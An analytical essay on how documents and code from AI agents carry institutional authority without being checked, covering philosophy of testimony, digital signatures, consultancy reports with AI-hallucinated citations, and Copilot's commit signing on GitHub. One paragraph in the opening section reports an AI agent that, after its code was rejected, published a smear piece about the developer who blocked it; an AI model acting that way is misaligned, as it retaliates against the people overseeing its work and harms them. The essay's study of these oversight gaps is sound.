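# How documents and code produced by AI agents gain institutional authority without being vetted

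## What an institution's name tells a reader

In *Ayinde v Haringey*, a 2025 English case, a barrister's court papers cited decisions that do not exist. The solicitor on the case said it was not their practice to check what counsel produced, according to Chambers' *What does Ayinde tell us about the use of AI in legal research*.

People who receive official papers rarely check them from scratch. A judge, a customer or a programmer installing a library sees whose name is on the work and gives it some trust before looking at the content. This trust is called institutional authority, and it attaches to many kinds of finished output, or artifacts, such as reports, software packages, emails, support tickets and commits (recorded changes to a body of code). Organisations now leave much of this work to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools and accounts to carry out tasks in several steps,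 with little or no human input along the way. An agent with access to a company's mailbox or signing key can send out work under the company's name that no employee has read.

A reader who relies on something from an organisation X is reasoning, mostly without noticing, like this:

1. This comes from X.
2. X puts its name only on what it has vetted.
3. X's vetting would have caught the errors that matter to me.
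4. So I may rely on it.

The three assumptions are the origin premise, the vetting premise and the adequacy premise. Vetting means that someone who can find errors in the content, and who has the authority to stop its release, checks it. A proofreader who knows no chemistry does not vet a safety data sheet, and neither does a chemist who first sees it after publication. Whether the adequacy premise holds depends on the reader. A lawyer's libel check of a book on bridges may be enough for the publisher, but it doesn't help an engineer who needs the load figures to be right.

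A reader of the papers in *Ayinde* would have been right to assume that they came from the lawyers concerned, but wrong to assume that they had been vetted. An agent with genuine credentials likewise produces documents that come from the named institution but haven't been vetted, and it can do so every few minutes.

Without an institution's name on a document, readers don't infer that an institution vetted it. HIIG's *The bot that bit back* (2026) describes how, in February 2026, an AI agent submitted code to an open-source project, was rejected, and published a smear piece about the developer who had blocked it. Readers of that piece could judge its content but had no organisation's reputation to rely on.

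### Forged papers and genuine accounts

Forgery makes the origin premise false, and people have worked on that problem for a very long time. *Diplomatics* (Duranti, 1989) traces the history of the discipline that grew out of it, the critical study of documents and their forms. Ancient law treated a document as authentic if it was kept in a temple, treasury, public office or archive, so people began taking forgeries to record offices to have them treated as authentic. To counter this, Justinian's civil code set out practical rules for recognising forgeries. In 1681 the Benedictine Jean Mabillon gave the subject a scholarly basis with a study of the ink, script, formulas, seals and chancery notes of some two hundred documents.

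Mabillon's tests are mostly tests of origin. A report that an agent writes and publishes through a company's own system would pass any modern equivalent, because the company's seal on it is real. The ancient trick of depositing forgeries in a record office is a closer parallel than forgery in general, because the office's custody was genuine but nobody had examined the document. The depositor knew the document was false, though, while an agent's report may involve no deceiver at all.

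The modern seal is a digital signature, which is made from a hash of the file. A hash is a short string that a public formula computes from a file. SHA-256, a common formula, gives 256 bits whatever the file's length. Changing one comma gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one, so the hash identifies the file. To sign a file, the signer needs two linked numbers: a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. The signer's software combines the private key with the file's hash to produce the signature. The recipient's software computes the hash again and uses the public key to test whether the signature fits. If it fits, whoever controls the private key signed exactly this file. To show whose key it is, a body the recipient already trusts signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to a particular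 organisation.

All of this machinery supports only the origin premise. Kainan and Hershman (2026), who work for the software vendor JFrog, acknowledge this limit in *Agentic process evidence*, which proposes a signed record of agents' working sessions. A valid signature shows that a particular signer produced a payload and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show whether the payload is true or leaves out something important. If an agent can use the key, it can sign a file nobody has opened, and its signature will be as valid as a careful director's.

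### Five properties that people run together

Someone who calls a document "official" or "verified" may mean any of five things. Archivists have long had to separate these meanings. Duranti (2008), in *Archival Diplomatics of Digital Records*, divides a record's trustworthiness into reliability, accuracy, authenticity and authentication. A slightly different division is more useful for the output of agents.

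| Property | Meaning | An artifact that has it and lacks the next |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The artifact names a source | An email with a bank's name in the sender line, which a stranger typed there |
| Authentication | Evidence ties the artifact to an account or key of the source it names | A statement that an intern sends from the company's real press account, without permission to speak for it |
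| Authorisation | The organisation gave the sender the power to issue this kind of artifact | A refund decision that a support agent has the power to send, and sends unread |
| Vetting | Someone competent, with the power to stop release, checked the content | A report whose reviewer compared every figure with a source table that was itself wrong |
| Accuracy | The content is true | (Nothing follows; an anonymous note with the right train times has accuracy and none of the other four) |

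The order does not rank reliability. A thoroughly vetted report can circulate as an unsigned plain text file, and many unauthorised remarks are true.

Much of the current work on agents concerns the upper rows. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes an organisation dealing with an unregistered agent that acts for a customer. It does not know who the customer is, whether the customer authorised the agent, what the agent is authorised to do, or whether it is the same agent the customer set up. The proposed remedy is registration, with credentials that the customer can withdraw. *How to Count AIs* (2026) calls for "thin" identification, which ties every action of an AI to a human principal so that a person can be held legally accountable.

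Both proposals would help a recipient who has suffered a loss find out whom to pursue, but neither ensures that anyone reads the text before it is published. A registered agent whose named owner gave it full power to publish can still publish a page that no one has looked at.

### Why relying on a name is reasonable at all

No reader could ignore names and check all content for themselves. Philosophers who study testimony, meaning belief on someone else's say-so, disagree mainly about what justifies it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes the two main camps. Reductionists, following David Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that those reasons must not rest on more testimony. Non-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, hold that people may believe what they hear unless they have a reason to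 doubt it. One objection to reductionism is that a traveller who asks a stranger for directions seems justified in believing the answer, despite knowing nothing about the stranger. Non-reductionism faces the objection that it would be gullible to believe an anonymous blogger just because there is no reason not to.

An institution's name matters on either view. For the reductionist, it links a document to a track record. A reader who could not judge this month's inflation estimate may know that the statistics office's earlier estimates held up. But a track record is evidence about the process that produced it. Some reductionists appeal to the reliability of testimony in general, and a standard objection is that testimony is too mixed for that, since friends may be reliable about their taste in music and hopeless about politics. Institutions are mixed too, so the record statisticians earned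 with their tables is little evidence about answers from an automated assistant on the same website. If agents take over the tables and the name stays the same, the old record becomes outdated without any visible sign.

Non-reductionists, who hold that readers may presume a statement is true unless they have a reason to doubt it, have a related worry. Learning that nobody checks an organisation's output would be such a reason. A reader who has not learned this keeps the presumption, so their belief is reasonable but poorly grounded.

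Track records are only part of what an institution's name tells a reader. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig points out in *Proxy Assertion* that someone who asserts something gives the audience permission to rely on it, and that the audience may hold the speaker to account. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, hold that only a speaker exposed to sanctions can assert anything. On their view, language models don't meet this condition, although people can use such systems to generate assertions on their own behalf.

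In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue that a machine's output justifies belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for it. They compare the machine to a parrot trained to squawk "that is red" at red things, an example they take from the philosopher Robert Brandom. The parrot is at most a measuring instrument, and a person has to vouch for it. Readers may well take an organisation's name on an agent's output as this vouching, but the name can appear there without anyone having vouched for the output. Sparrow and Flenady warn against the shortcut of holding people to claims they never stood behind.

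A critic can answer that reliability is enough and that responsibility adds nothing to the evidence. Brandom grants that if a parrot reliably says "red" when it sees something red, one may infer from its call that something red is there. In practice, the two sides are closer than they look. A recipient who had a measured error rate for this agent on this kind of task would have good grounds for relying on it, but somebody has to have measured that rate, and a letterhead doesn't provide it.

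### When the words are the organisation's own

Organisations speak through people. Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, sets out a theory of how they do this, starting from ordinary cases of acting through someone else, or proxy agency. If a homeowner who is abroad gives a friend a power of attorney and the friend signs the sale, the owner has sold the house. Ludwig also cites the lawyers whose filing puts a corporation into bankruptcy and the Senate whose vote brings the United States into a treaty. A spokesperson works in the same way. The principal has to designate the spokesperson, and the audience has to understand the arrangement and know who holds the role.

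Jennifer Lackey's *Group Assertion* (2017) gives more exact conditions. A group asserts something through a spokesperson when the spokesperson reasonably intends to convey it, has the authority to convey information in that domain, and speaks by virtue of that authority. Lackey's main example is awkward for anyone who relies on the vetting premise. Philip Morris hires an outside spokesperson and takes the position that smoking is safe, no matter what. A journalist asks about disease X, which no one at the company has heard of, and the spokesperson says that smoking does not cause it. On Lackey's account, the company has asserted this, although none of its members has considered it.

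A document issued with an organisation's authority counts as the organisation's own words, whether or not anyone there has checked it. Readers may infer that someone has, because they assume an organisation will take care over words it must answer for. That assumption is often fair.

Suppose a company gives an agent a mailbox so that it can collect invoices and sign in to suppliers' websites, but does not authorize it to speak for the company. A customer writes to the agent by mistake to ask whether a heater is safe in a bathroom, and the agent replies that it is. The message comes from the company's domain and passes every authentication check. Has the company told the customer that the heater is safe?

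On Lackey's conditions it has not. The agent has no authority over any domain of statements, so it cannot be speaking by virtue of such authority. Even the intention is in doubt. In a footnote Lackey imagines a system that combines the submissions of three committee members into a public report whose conclusion none of them has seen. Nobody intends to convey that conclusion, so readers learn it "from the system, not from the group". Ludwig's account gives the same verdict on the heater email by a shorter route, because no one designated the agent to speak. Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, would add that a principal is the author only of acts within the power it granted, and that a proxy has to accept the role. The legal definition of agency that *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) quotes asks for a similar consent, which software does not give. (A court might still hold the company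 to the email under the doctrine of apparent authority, which looks at how matters appeared to the recipient.)

The customer can see none of this. From outside, the email is indistinguishable from one that the product safety team wrote.

The case is harder if managers watch the invoice agent answer customers for six months and let it carry on. Lackey allows that authority can come from silence. A protester who keeps talking to the press, without objection from the others, ends up speaking for them. The managers may likewise have authorized the agent without ever deciding to. The case is also harder if the company did tell the agent to answer product questions and it gets the heater wrong. Lackey distinguishes a rogue spokesperson, who speaks without authority and whose words the group may disown, from a bad one, who has authority and uses it incompetently. The bad spokesperson's words belong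 to the group, which has to retract them. An authorized agent looks like the bad spokesperson, provided that software can be a spokesperson.

That proviso is disputed. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that treating chatbots as proxies cannot settle who answers for what they say, and that responsibility seems to fall on the chatbot itself, which it regards as a dilemma. The theory of group assertion is also unsettled. Marsili (2023), in *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, objects that Lackey's account cannot distinguish assertions from other speech acts, and Garibay Garcia, in *Authority and group assertion*, rejects the standard division into statements that members make jointly and statements that spokespersons make. Ludwig and Lackey also disagree about the audience's role. For Lackey, a police spokeswoman still speaks for her department even if a sexist town refuses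 to listen to her. Ludwig replies that the wider community's acceptance of the legal system sustains her role. If Ludwig is right that an audience must know about the arrangement, a company that lets customers mistake its agent for a human employee has not fully established it.

### Unvetted work before agents

Institutions put out unchecked work before AI. The solicitor in *Ayinde* described a habit of not checking counsel's work, and office newsletters and slide decks sometimes go out unread. Readers who assumed that an institution had vetted its documents were always partly giving it the benefit of the doubt. If human work gained authority without much checking, it is fair to ask why an agent's work should have to meet a higher standard.

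An institution's name is informative partly because human work usually had one reader, its author. Authors are poor at finding their own mistakes, but they know roughly what they meant to say and can decide not to send the work. When an agent both drafts and sends it, even that weak check disappears.

An institution's name also tells a reader less if output grows faster than vetting. Suppose an organisation issues 1,000 documents a year. One draft in ten has a serious error, staff vet 90% of drafts, and vetting finds and fixes 80% of the errors in those drafts. The share of issued documents with a serious error is 0.1 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 2.8%, or 28 documents. Agents then raise output to 10,000 documents, of which staff vet 3,000. If the error rate and the effectiveness of vetting stay the same, the faulty share rises to 0.1 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.8) = 7.6%, or 760 documents. The organisation vets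 more than three times as many documents, but its name is a weaker sign that a document is sound. More accurate agents could make up the difference, but to return to 2.8%, they would have to make serious errors in fewer than 4% of drafts, compared with 10% for people.

Kainan and Hershman cite Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, who said in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn. Pichai added that engineers approve the code, so it appears to be vetted. With AI generating so much of it, a great deal now depends on what that approval involves.

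Speed changes what happens after a mistake. In *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*, V, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compare two cases involving the same patch. In one, a developer reads it before accepting it. In the other, an agent commits it without review, and nobody notices a subtle fault until the software fails in use. A careful user should ask for different evidence in each case. They also describe an assumption that is harmless while a design is under discussion, but that later agents treat as settled once another agent has written code that depends on it.

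Readers could once take a missing reference or a clumsy paragraph as a sign that a document was still a draft, or that its author didn't know the subject well. Language models write equally well whether or not they are right. The court in *Ayinde* warned that such tools may make "confident assertions that are simply untrue", in a passage that the law firm Browne Jacobson quotes.

Kainan and Hershman observe that controls on software assume the author stays around, so a reviewer can ask a colleague months later why a line is there. Once an agent's session ends, there is no such colleague to ask. In *Ayinde*, by contrast, the judges could question a barrister. They received an apology, though no coherent explanation, and could refer a solicitor to the regulator.

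## Reports issued under an institution's name

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body that publishes guidance on securing cloud computing, issues two kinds of research under its name. Volunteer experts write the older kind in working groups that cover more than 20 areas, and security professionals from around the world can comment on their drafts. The CSA calls this process the Research Lifecycle and publishes a description of it. On its *CSA Research* page, it describes the results as "both vendor-neutral and consensus driven".

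The newer kind comes from CSA Labs, whose website attributes its notes to an automated research pipeline. On 24 October 2026, the site's index listed 116 research notes and 47 briefings for that month, nearly seven items a day. PDFs of the notes carry a notice that they have not undergone official CSA review.

Outsiders usually have to guess how an organisation produced a document and whether anyone there checked it, but CSA has disclosed that an automated process produced the notes and that its official reviewers did not review them. By CSA's own account, then, the notes were not vetted, at least if vetting means the process that gave CSA's research its standing. An employee may still have read some of the notes before they went online.

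Vetting at this pace would be labor-intensive but possible. If a competent reviewer needed two hours per item, the 163 items would take 326 hours. October had 17 working days up to the 24th, so the job would need two or three people working full time. Volunteers who comment on drafts in their spare time could hardly keep up.

The notice helps only people who see it, such as those who open the PDF. Someone who sees two of the note's sentences on a colleague's slide, credited to "Cloud Security Alliance, 2026", has no reason to treat them as part of an unreviewed draft, because a peer-reviewed working-group paper would have the same credit line.

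### KPMG's 45 citations

Readers of KPMG's *Total Experience* had no such notice. KPMG International, which coordinates the accounting and consulting firms of the KPMG network, published the report in October 2025. It covers how companies treat their customers and use AI agents. The report presents the latest round of a customer survey with a 16-year history, based on 80,594 interviews about 2,684 brands in 16 countries and regions. Case studies from each country follow, with 45 endnotes. Five partners of KPMG in Belgium signed the foreword to the Belgian edition.

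GPTZero, a company that sells an AI detector and a citation checker, looked for the source behind each of KPMG's endnotes. *Chasing the Hallucinations* reports that 40 of the 45 titles are wrong and that five citations accurately point to a real source. Another 28 probably refer to a real source but contain a false component, such as a paraphrased title or a wrong author. The remaining 12 are too vague to show which source KPMG meant, or whether there is one.

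KPMG's endnotes often name the subject of an article as its author. For example, a blog post about Transport for London (TfL) is cited as a publication by TfL. Other errors concern what the source is about. In one case study, KPMG wrote that the Austrian electricity provider Verbund uses AI agents for real-time analytics. The closest match for the endnote is a press release about Verbund's venture capital unit investing in the Swedish start-up Qurrent, and it does not mention AI agents. In a source about the Dutch telecoms company KPN, the "agents" are humans.

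A citation can be sloppy while the claim it supports is true, and the reverse can happen too. GPTZero judged separately whether the sources it could identify support KPMG's claims. Combining its two sets of verdicts gives this:

| Citation | Source supports the claim | Supports it in part | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Altered or partly false (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |

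GPTZero did not assess whether the 12 vague citations supported KPMG's claims. Of the 28 defective citations, 11 lead to a source that supports the claim, while only one of the five accurate citations fully supports it. The numbers are small and some of the verdicts are debatable. GPTZero marked down a Mercedes-Benz citation because the source was of poor quality, and one of the accurate citations fails only because its footnote seems to be placed two paragraphs too late. Even so, a reviewer who only checked that each source existed would have missed some of the false claims and flagged several true ones.

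KPMG wrote that the Swiss bank UBS "integrates AI agents across investment advisory, risk management, and compliance monitoring". The endnote gives the correct title of a real article about UBS and a Microsoft AI platform, but GPTZero found no description of agents in the article. UBS told the Financial Times that KPMG's claims were "factually incorrect".

GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding bad citations, and its article ends by recommending its own checker. GPTZero says the tool flags any citation it cannot verify online, so it also raises false alarms. But the Financial Times verified the errors and approached the organisations concerned, so the case against KPMG doesn't depend on the tool. The newspaper's article also appeared on Swissinfo as *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI*. (Hallucinations are false statements that a language model presents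 as fact.) Swiss Federal Railways called KPMG's description of its AI agents "not accurate", and TfL called the claim about its agents "misleading". KPMG had also written that NHS Greater Manchester used AI to predict hospital readmissions, triage patients and automate referrals. The apparent source was a press release about a tool for diagnosing lung cancer, and a spokesperson said the claim "doesn't really align" with it.

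These organisations knew what AI they used. KPMG could have learned that the two sentences about UBS were wrong by sending them to UBS before publication, and for about eight months anyone else could have done the same.

### What is known about KPMG's process

Nobody outside KPMG has shown how the firm produced the report. GPTZero suspects that the writers used an AI referencing tool, because a person would not paraphrase titles or mistake subjects for authors so consistently. It also suspects that someone asked an AI research tool for companies using agentic AI in each market, and that the tool added agents that the sources did not mention. GPTZero's AI detector rated several of the case studies as likely AI-generated.

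Endnotes 32 to 40 are formatted differently from the rest, with titles in quotation marks, and they include four of the five accurate citations. GPTZero infers that a better tool produced these nine notes or that a person edited them. They belong to the chapters on Slovakia, Switzerland and Türkiye, so different people may have compiled the entries for those countries. If so, the quality of the sourcing varied between chapters published under a single name.

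GPTZero suspects that "no human at KPMG double-checked the citations, the claims, or the sources", but it is inferring this from the errors. Someone may have reviewed the report for style, or checked the survey figures but not the case studies. The difference matters to KPMG, which has to decide what to fix, but it matters less to a reader who relied on the UBS claim. That reader assumed that someone had checked the case studies and that the check was adequate, and at least one of those assumptions was false.

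A KPMG International spokesman told the Financial Times that the firm expects its people to follow its guidelines on AI, "including human oversight to validate content and verify independent sources". A client who asked beforehand whether KPMG required vetting would therefore have been reassured. The spokesman said the firm was investigating the circumstances of publication.

The report also has a disclaimer on its last page, where KPMG states that it cannot guarantee the accuracy of the information and that no one should act on it without professional advice. CSA's notice is about a particular note and the review it did not have, but KPMG's wording is general. A carefully checked report could carry the same disclaimer, so readers cannot use it to tell whether a report was carefully checked.

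### How the claims spread

The report first spread through KPMG's own network. Member firms issued local editions that were generally identical except for the foreword and contact details, so the Belgian edition had Belgian partners' names on case studies about Japan and Mexico. Each edition gave local readers another familiar name to trust, but a new foreword did not mean that anyone had checked the contents again.

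In the British chapter, KPMG described how the energy company Octopus uses AI agents in its Kraken platform to manage billing and optimise household appliances in real time. GPTZero found that the source only partly supports this, because KPMG wrongly described Kraken as operating at the household level. *KPMG’s Customer Experience Excellence Report Highlights Global CX Trends*, in the trade publication CXM, then reproduced the case study word for word as an example of a company "leading the way". The description now appeared under CXM's name as well as KPMG's, though apparently neither had checked it with Octopus.

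KPMG wrote in a report that its research showed 55% of chief executives ranked AI as "their top investment priority". Customer Experience Dive, a trade news site, repeated the figure about a week after publication and attributed it to KPMG. In *Modernising the Contact Center for Always On CX*, Wilkinson (January 2026) stated the figure as fact in a passage on KPMG's report and used it to argue that contact centres should invest in AI.

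It is hard to say whether the 55% is wrong. GPTZero points out that KPMG's survey of chief executives from the same month gives 71%, and *crafting total experience with agentic ai*, from KPMG's Irish firm, offers the report for download next to that higher figure. But the 71% are executives who call AI "a top investment priority". An executive can have several top priorities, so fewer would name AI as the single highest one. GPTZero allows that there may be an innocent explanation. The claim has no endnote, only the words "KPMG research", so the journalists who repeated it had no specific source to check.

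GPTZero also says a major Czech newspaper covered the report, and it presents two conversations, one with ChatGPT and one with Gemini, in which the chatbot cites the report. If GPTZero is right about the report's origins, an AI tool produced a claim, KPMG's name made it credible, and other AI systems then gave it to users as the finding of a respected firm. Edward Tian, GPTZero's chief executive, calls the results "second-hand hallucinations". The two conversations show that chatbots have cited the report, but not how often they do so.

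KPMG took the report down in June 2026, but the articles that had repeated it were not corrected as a result. Wilkinson's had no correction a few days later, and those in CXM and Customer Experience Dive still had none in July.

News articles about the errors also changed some details. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*, credits KPMG with coining "vibe citing", GPTZero's name for careless AI-generated references. The article also treats the 55% as a contradiction of KPMG's own data and omits GPTZero's caveat. In the headline of Constantin (2026), *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said*, the organisations call the claims "made up", which is stronger than the wording TfL and the NHS used.

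### Other consultancies and governments

KPMG's report is one of several. In October 2025 the Associated Press reported that Deloitte would repay part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a review of Australia's welfare compliance system. The original version of the review contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The following month The Independent, a news outlet in Newfoundland and Labrador, found that a health workforce plan Deloitte had written for the province cited papers that do not exist. EY retracted a study in May 2026, and GPTZero has since published an investigation of Accenture.

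Governments have issued faulty documents too. In May 2025 the news site NOTUS found that a US presidential commission's report on children's health, the *Make America Healthy Again* (MAHA) report, cited studies that do not exist. South Africa's communications minister withdrew a draft national policy on AI after the news site News24 reported fictitious references in it. Der Spiegel reported similar faults in publications of ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

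| Document | Fault | Who found it | How long it stood | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte Australia, welfare review | Invented quotation, non-existent references | Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic | About three months | Corrected version, partial refund |
| Deloitte Canada, health workforce plan | Non-existent papers | The Independent | About six months | Corrected citations, stood by recommendations |
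| EY Canada, study | Fake footnotes and other errors | GPTZero | Until May 2026 | Retraction |
| KPMG, *Total Experience* | False case studies, altered citations | GPTZero | About eight months | Withdrawal, internal investigation |
| US MAHA report | Non-existent studies | NOTUS | One week | Corrected version |
| South Africa, draft AI policy | Fictitious references | News24 | A few weeks | Withdrawal |
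| ENISA, threat reports | Faulty and non-existent sources | Researchers at a German university | Some months | Acknowledged errors |

In every row, an outsider found the fault. The Australian and Canadian governments had paid for their reports and published them, so those documents had passed through two institutions before anyone looked up the references. Each institution may have assumed that the other had checked them. A citizen who saw both names on the cover would have trusted the report more than either name justified.

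The evidence about AI's role varies a good deal. Deloitte disclosed in the corrected version of the Australian report that its team had used a generative AI system, and said that AI had supported a small number of citations in the Canadian plan. For the MAHA report, the evidence comes from the references, where the Washington Post found that some web addresses contained a marker that OpenAI's tools insert. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, spoke of "formatting issues".

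That defence has some merit when a reference has a garbled title but a real source behind it, like many of KPMG's. It has none when the study does not exist, or when the source is real but about something else. In the latter case, correcting the title would still leave the claim unsupported.

Only CSA's document is known to be the work of an agent. A consultant pasting a chatbot's answer into a draft could have caused any of the other failures. They are still good evidence about vetting, because they show what these institutions let through when people were nominally in charge at every step. An agent with access to the same publishing system would face the same checks or fewer.

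Professional rules do not guarantee a better result. According to the Financial Times article, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell admitted in April 2026 that a filing in a bankruptcy case contained numerous AI-generated errors, including misreadings of the US bankruptcy code. The opposing side has a motive to check a court filing, but no reader has a similar motive to check a free report on customer experience, and the companies it portrays favorably have little reason to complain.

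### How common faulty reports are

A list of exposed cases cannot show what fraction of institutional reports are faulty (f), because the number of exposures also depends on how many reports institutions issue (N), what fraction outsiders examine (c), and how likely an examination is to find the fault (d). If outsiders choose reports without regard to quality, the expected number of exposures is N × f × c × d.

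Suppose institutions issue 10,000 reports in a year and outsiders expose ten as faulty. If outsiders examined every report and missed nothing, 0.1% of the reports were faulty. If they examined only 1% of the reports, the faulty fraction would be 10%. Ten exposed reports are consistent with either figure, and nobody has measured the share of reports that outsiders examine.

Outsiders don't choose which reports to check at random either. GPTZero found KPMG's report through an automated search for documents with suspect citations, so the share of bad reports among those it investigates is bound to be higher than among reports in general. Journalists prefer famous names. On the other hand, a non-existent study is about the easiest fault to find, since searching for the title is usually enough. The UBS claim cited a real source, so finding the fault required someone to read the article or call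 the bank. Faults of that kind probably go unnoticed more often.

An audit of biomedical journals, published in The Lancet in 2026, covered 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. That is about one reference in 24,000, and an average of 1.4 per affected paper. The rate rose over the period covered. An audit this large has to rely on software that compares each reference with records of published work. Journal references suit this method because they usually give authors, a full title and a year, and often an identifier.

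KPMG's endnotes have few of these details, which is why neither GPTZero's software nor its in-house expert could trace 12 of them. GPTZero found a probable real source for 33 of the 45, so a strict count of cited works that do not exist might be low or even zero. That count would also leave out the report's false claims about UBS and Swiss Federal Railways.

The Lancet figure is therefore a poor guide to consultancy and government reports. It could be too low for them, because journal papers go through editors and referees while many institutional reports have no outside reviewer, or too high, because academics are under pressure to publish many papers and a single biomedical paper may have more references than KPMG's whole report. The audit does show that fabricated references get past editors and referees, though they were still a very small fraction of the total.

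Estimating how often institutional reports contain serious faults would require a random sample from a defined list, such as everything the large consultancies and national ministries published in one year, and a person to check the reports' claims against their sources. If checkers who reliably catch serious faults found none in a sample of 300 reports, the true rate would very probably be below 1%, because at a rate of 1% a sample of that size would contain no faulty reports only about 5% of the time.

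## Commits and pull requests made by coding agents

Software projects keep better records of authorship than consultancies, whose reports outsiders can read without being able to tell who wrote which sentence. Most projects use Git, a program that stores every change to a code base along with the name of whoever made it, and many accept a change only after a second person has approved it. But developers designed these records for human authors, and agents can now fill in most of the fields.

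To change a program, a developer works on a separate line of development, called a branch, and saves the work as one or more commits, each with a message describing the change. On a hosting site such as GitHub, the developer then opens a pull request to ask the project's maintainers to add those commits to the main branch. Other developers read the changed lines (the diff), comment on them, and approve the request or ask for corrections. Once someone with the necessary rights merges the pull request, the change is part of the program. Owners can also make the main branch a protected branch, so that the site blocks merges that don't meet certain conditions. These can include passing tests, signed commits or an approval, but only the approval requires anyone to look at the code.

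### Who fills in the names

A commit can carry five marks of identity, and Git accepts it whatever they contain.

| Field | What it should record | Who sets it | What checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Who wrote the change | The settings of the program that makes the commit | Nothing |
| Committer | Who recorded the change in the repository | The same settings | Nothing |
| Co-authored-by line | Who else contributed | Whoever writes the commit message, including an agent | Nothing |
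| Signed-off-by line | Who vouches for the right to submit the change | Whoever writes the commit message | Software can check that the line is there, but not who typed it |
| Signature | Whose key signed the commit | Software with access to a private key | GitHub tests it against a public key it can link to the signer |

In March 2026, a contributor to CPython, the standard version of the Python language, tried to fix a bug with Copilot, GitHub's coding agent. *CLA Bot and AI Agents?* (2026), a thread on Python's discussion site, reproduces one of the commits. The author field names a Copilot bot account, a co-author line names the contributor, and another line links to a log of the agent's session. The Python Software Foundation asks contributors to sign a licence agreement, and its bot blocked the pull request, because it looks only at the author field and had no signed agreement from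 Copilot. The contributor got round this by rewriting the commits' author lines. The fix was to a text field, and it gave the reviewers no new information about the code. (The contributor did say that they had tested the work and would not submit anything they didn't understand.)

A CPython maintainer explained in the thread that Git "is not an identity system" and that anyone can type anything into the author field. GitHub then attributes the commit to whichever account matches the text. The maintainer advised people who want to avoid the problem to have Copilot use their name and email from the start, and added that reviewers should notice when a commit names an author who has taken no part in the discussion.

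People can also pass off their own work as an agent's. In *GitHub Copilot and Signed Commits* (2025), a developer copied Copilot's details into their own commit, and GitHub displayed it as Copilot's. The only sign that Copilot hadn't made the commit was the lack of a green "Verified" badge.

### What the "Verified" badge establishes

GitHub shows a "Verified" badge when it can confirm a commit's signature. Like any valid signature, it is evidence only of the commit's origin, and it establishes less about that than many readers would assume, because the signature belongs to the committer, who may not be the author. GitHub's *About commit signature verification* describes an optional "vigilant mode" for authors who worry about this. If the author has turned it on and someone else signs the commit, GitHub labels the commit "Partially verified", because the signature "doesn't guarantee the consent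 of the author". Vigilant mode is off by default, and without it the same commit gets the full "Verified" badge.

GitHub also keeps the result of its check permanently. If a developer leaves the organisation, or revokes a stolen key, their already verified commits stay verified. Projects therefore keep the badges on old commits when someone changes keys, but the badge only shows that a commit passed a check in the past. GitHub signs commits made through its website with its own key, so the badge on those commits depends on who was logged in. A genuine commit can also lose its badge when maintainers choose the "rebase and merge" option, because GitHub writes modified copies of the commits and cannot sign them on the developer's behalf.

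A change that opens a security hole gets the same badge as the change that later closes it.

### How Copilot came to satisfy the signing rule

Copilot's cloud agent runs on GitHub's servers. When someone gives it a task, it writes the code, runs tests and opens a pull request. The commits list Copilot as the author and the person who set the task as co-author. Since March 2026, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*, each commit message has also included a permanent link to the session's log. The log shows the agent's internal reasoning and the tools it used, according to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*. Anyone with access to the repository can open the log, and users can archive sessions but not delete them.

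For about its first year, the agent could not sign commits, which kept it out of repositories that require signatures. Organisations require them to stop attackers from passing off malicious code as a trusted developer's. The developer who impersonated Copilot had to switch off this requirement to accept the agent's pull request. They decided the productivity gain was worth it because the organisation also relied on code review and security testing.

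On 3 April 2026, Copilot began signing every commit, which lets it work in repositories that require signed commits, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits*. That requirement would have blocked a Copilot pull request the day before and allowed an identical one the day after, even though no more people had read the code.

The rule still serves its technical purpose. It shows, in GitHub's words, "that the commit was genuinely made by the agent", and that nobody has altered it since. But a team may have adopted the rule to make sure that every change came from a developer it knew, and on a Copilot commit the badge is evidence that the change came from a machine. A colleague who has learned to read the green label as "one of us did this" now has to check the author's name as well.

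The new arrangement is better than the old one because teams no longer have to drop the signing rule for everyone in order to use the agent, and an impostor's commit no longer looks like a real one from Copilot. But people may mistake a signing rule for a review rule, and GitHub has separate settings for the two. If a repository requires approvals, GitHub does not count an approval from the person who asked Copilot for the change, so someone else has to approve it. If the repository requires only signatures, that person can merge the change unread. The vendor Tenki singles out required signatures without required approvals as the combination to audit for. Even an approval shows only that someone pressed a button and does not show how much they read.

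### Tool or contributor

Developers disagree about whether the commit record should name an agent. In the CPython thread, one developer called the co-author line a "marketing gimmick" by AI companies. On this view, an agent is a tool and the author is the person who answers for the code, which is why the field includes an email address. Another pointed out that an agent's name appears only if the agent makes the commit itself, and wondered whether the human then knows what is being submitted under their name. The contributor who started the thread felt that deleting the agent's name wouldn't be transparent.

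The disagreement over whether to name a coding agent in a commit is partly about what the record is for. Naming software is useless or even counterproductive if the record is meant to identify the person responsible, but leaving the agent out is misleading if the record is meant to show reviewers and later readers how the code was produced. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have tried to serve both purposes.

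The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding a Signed-off-by line, because only a human can certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short statement in which contributors confirm that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The DCO doesn't cover whether the code works, so the kernel separately requires the human submitter to review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. An assistant that hunts for bugs must disclose what it could not build or test, and it "must never send anything itself". A person's sign-off on AI-generated kernel code therefore implies that they have vetted it, provided they followed the review rule, but Git can't be used to check whether they did.

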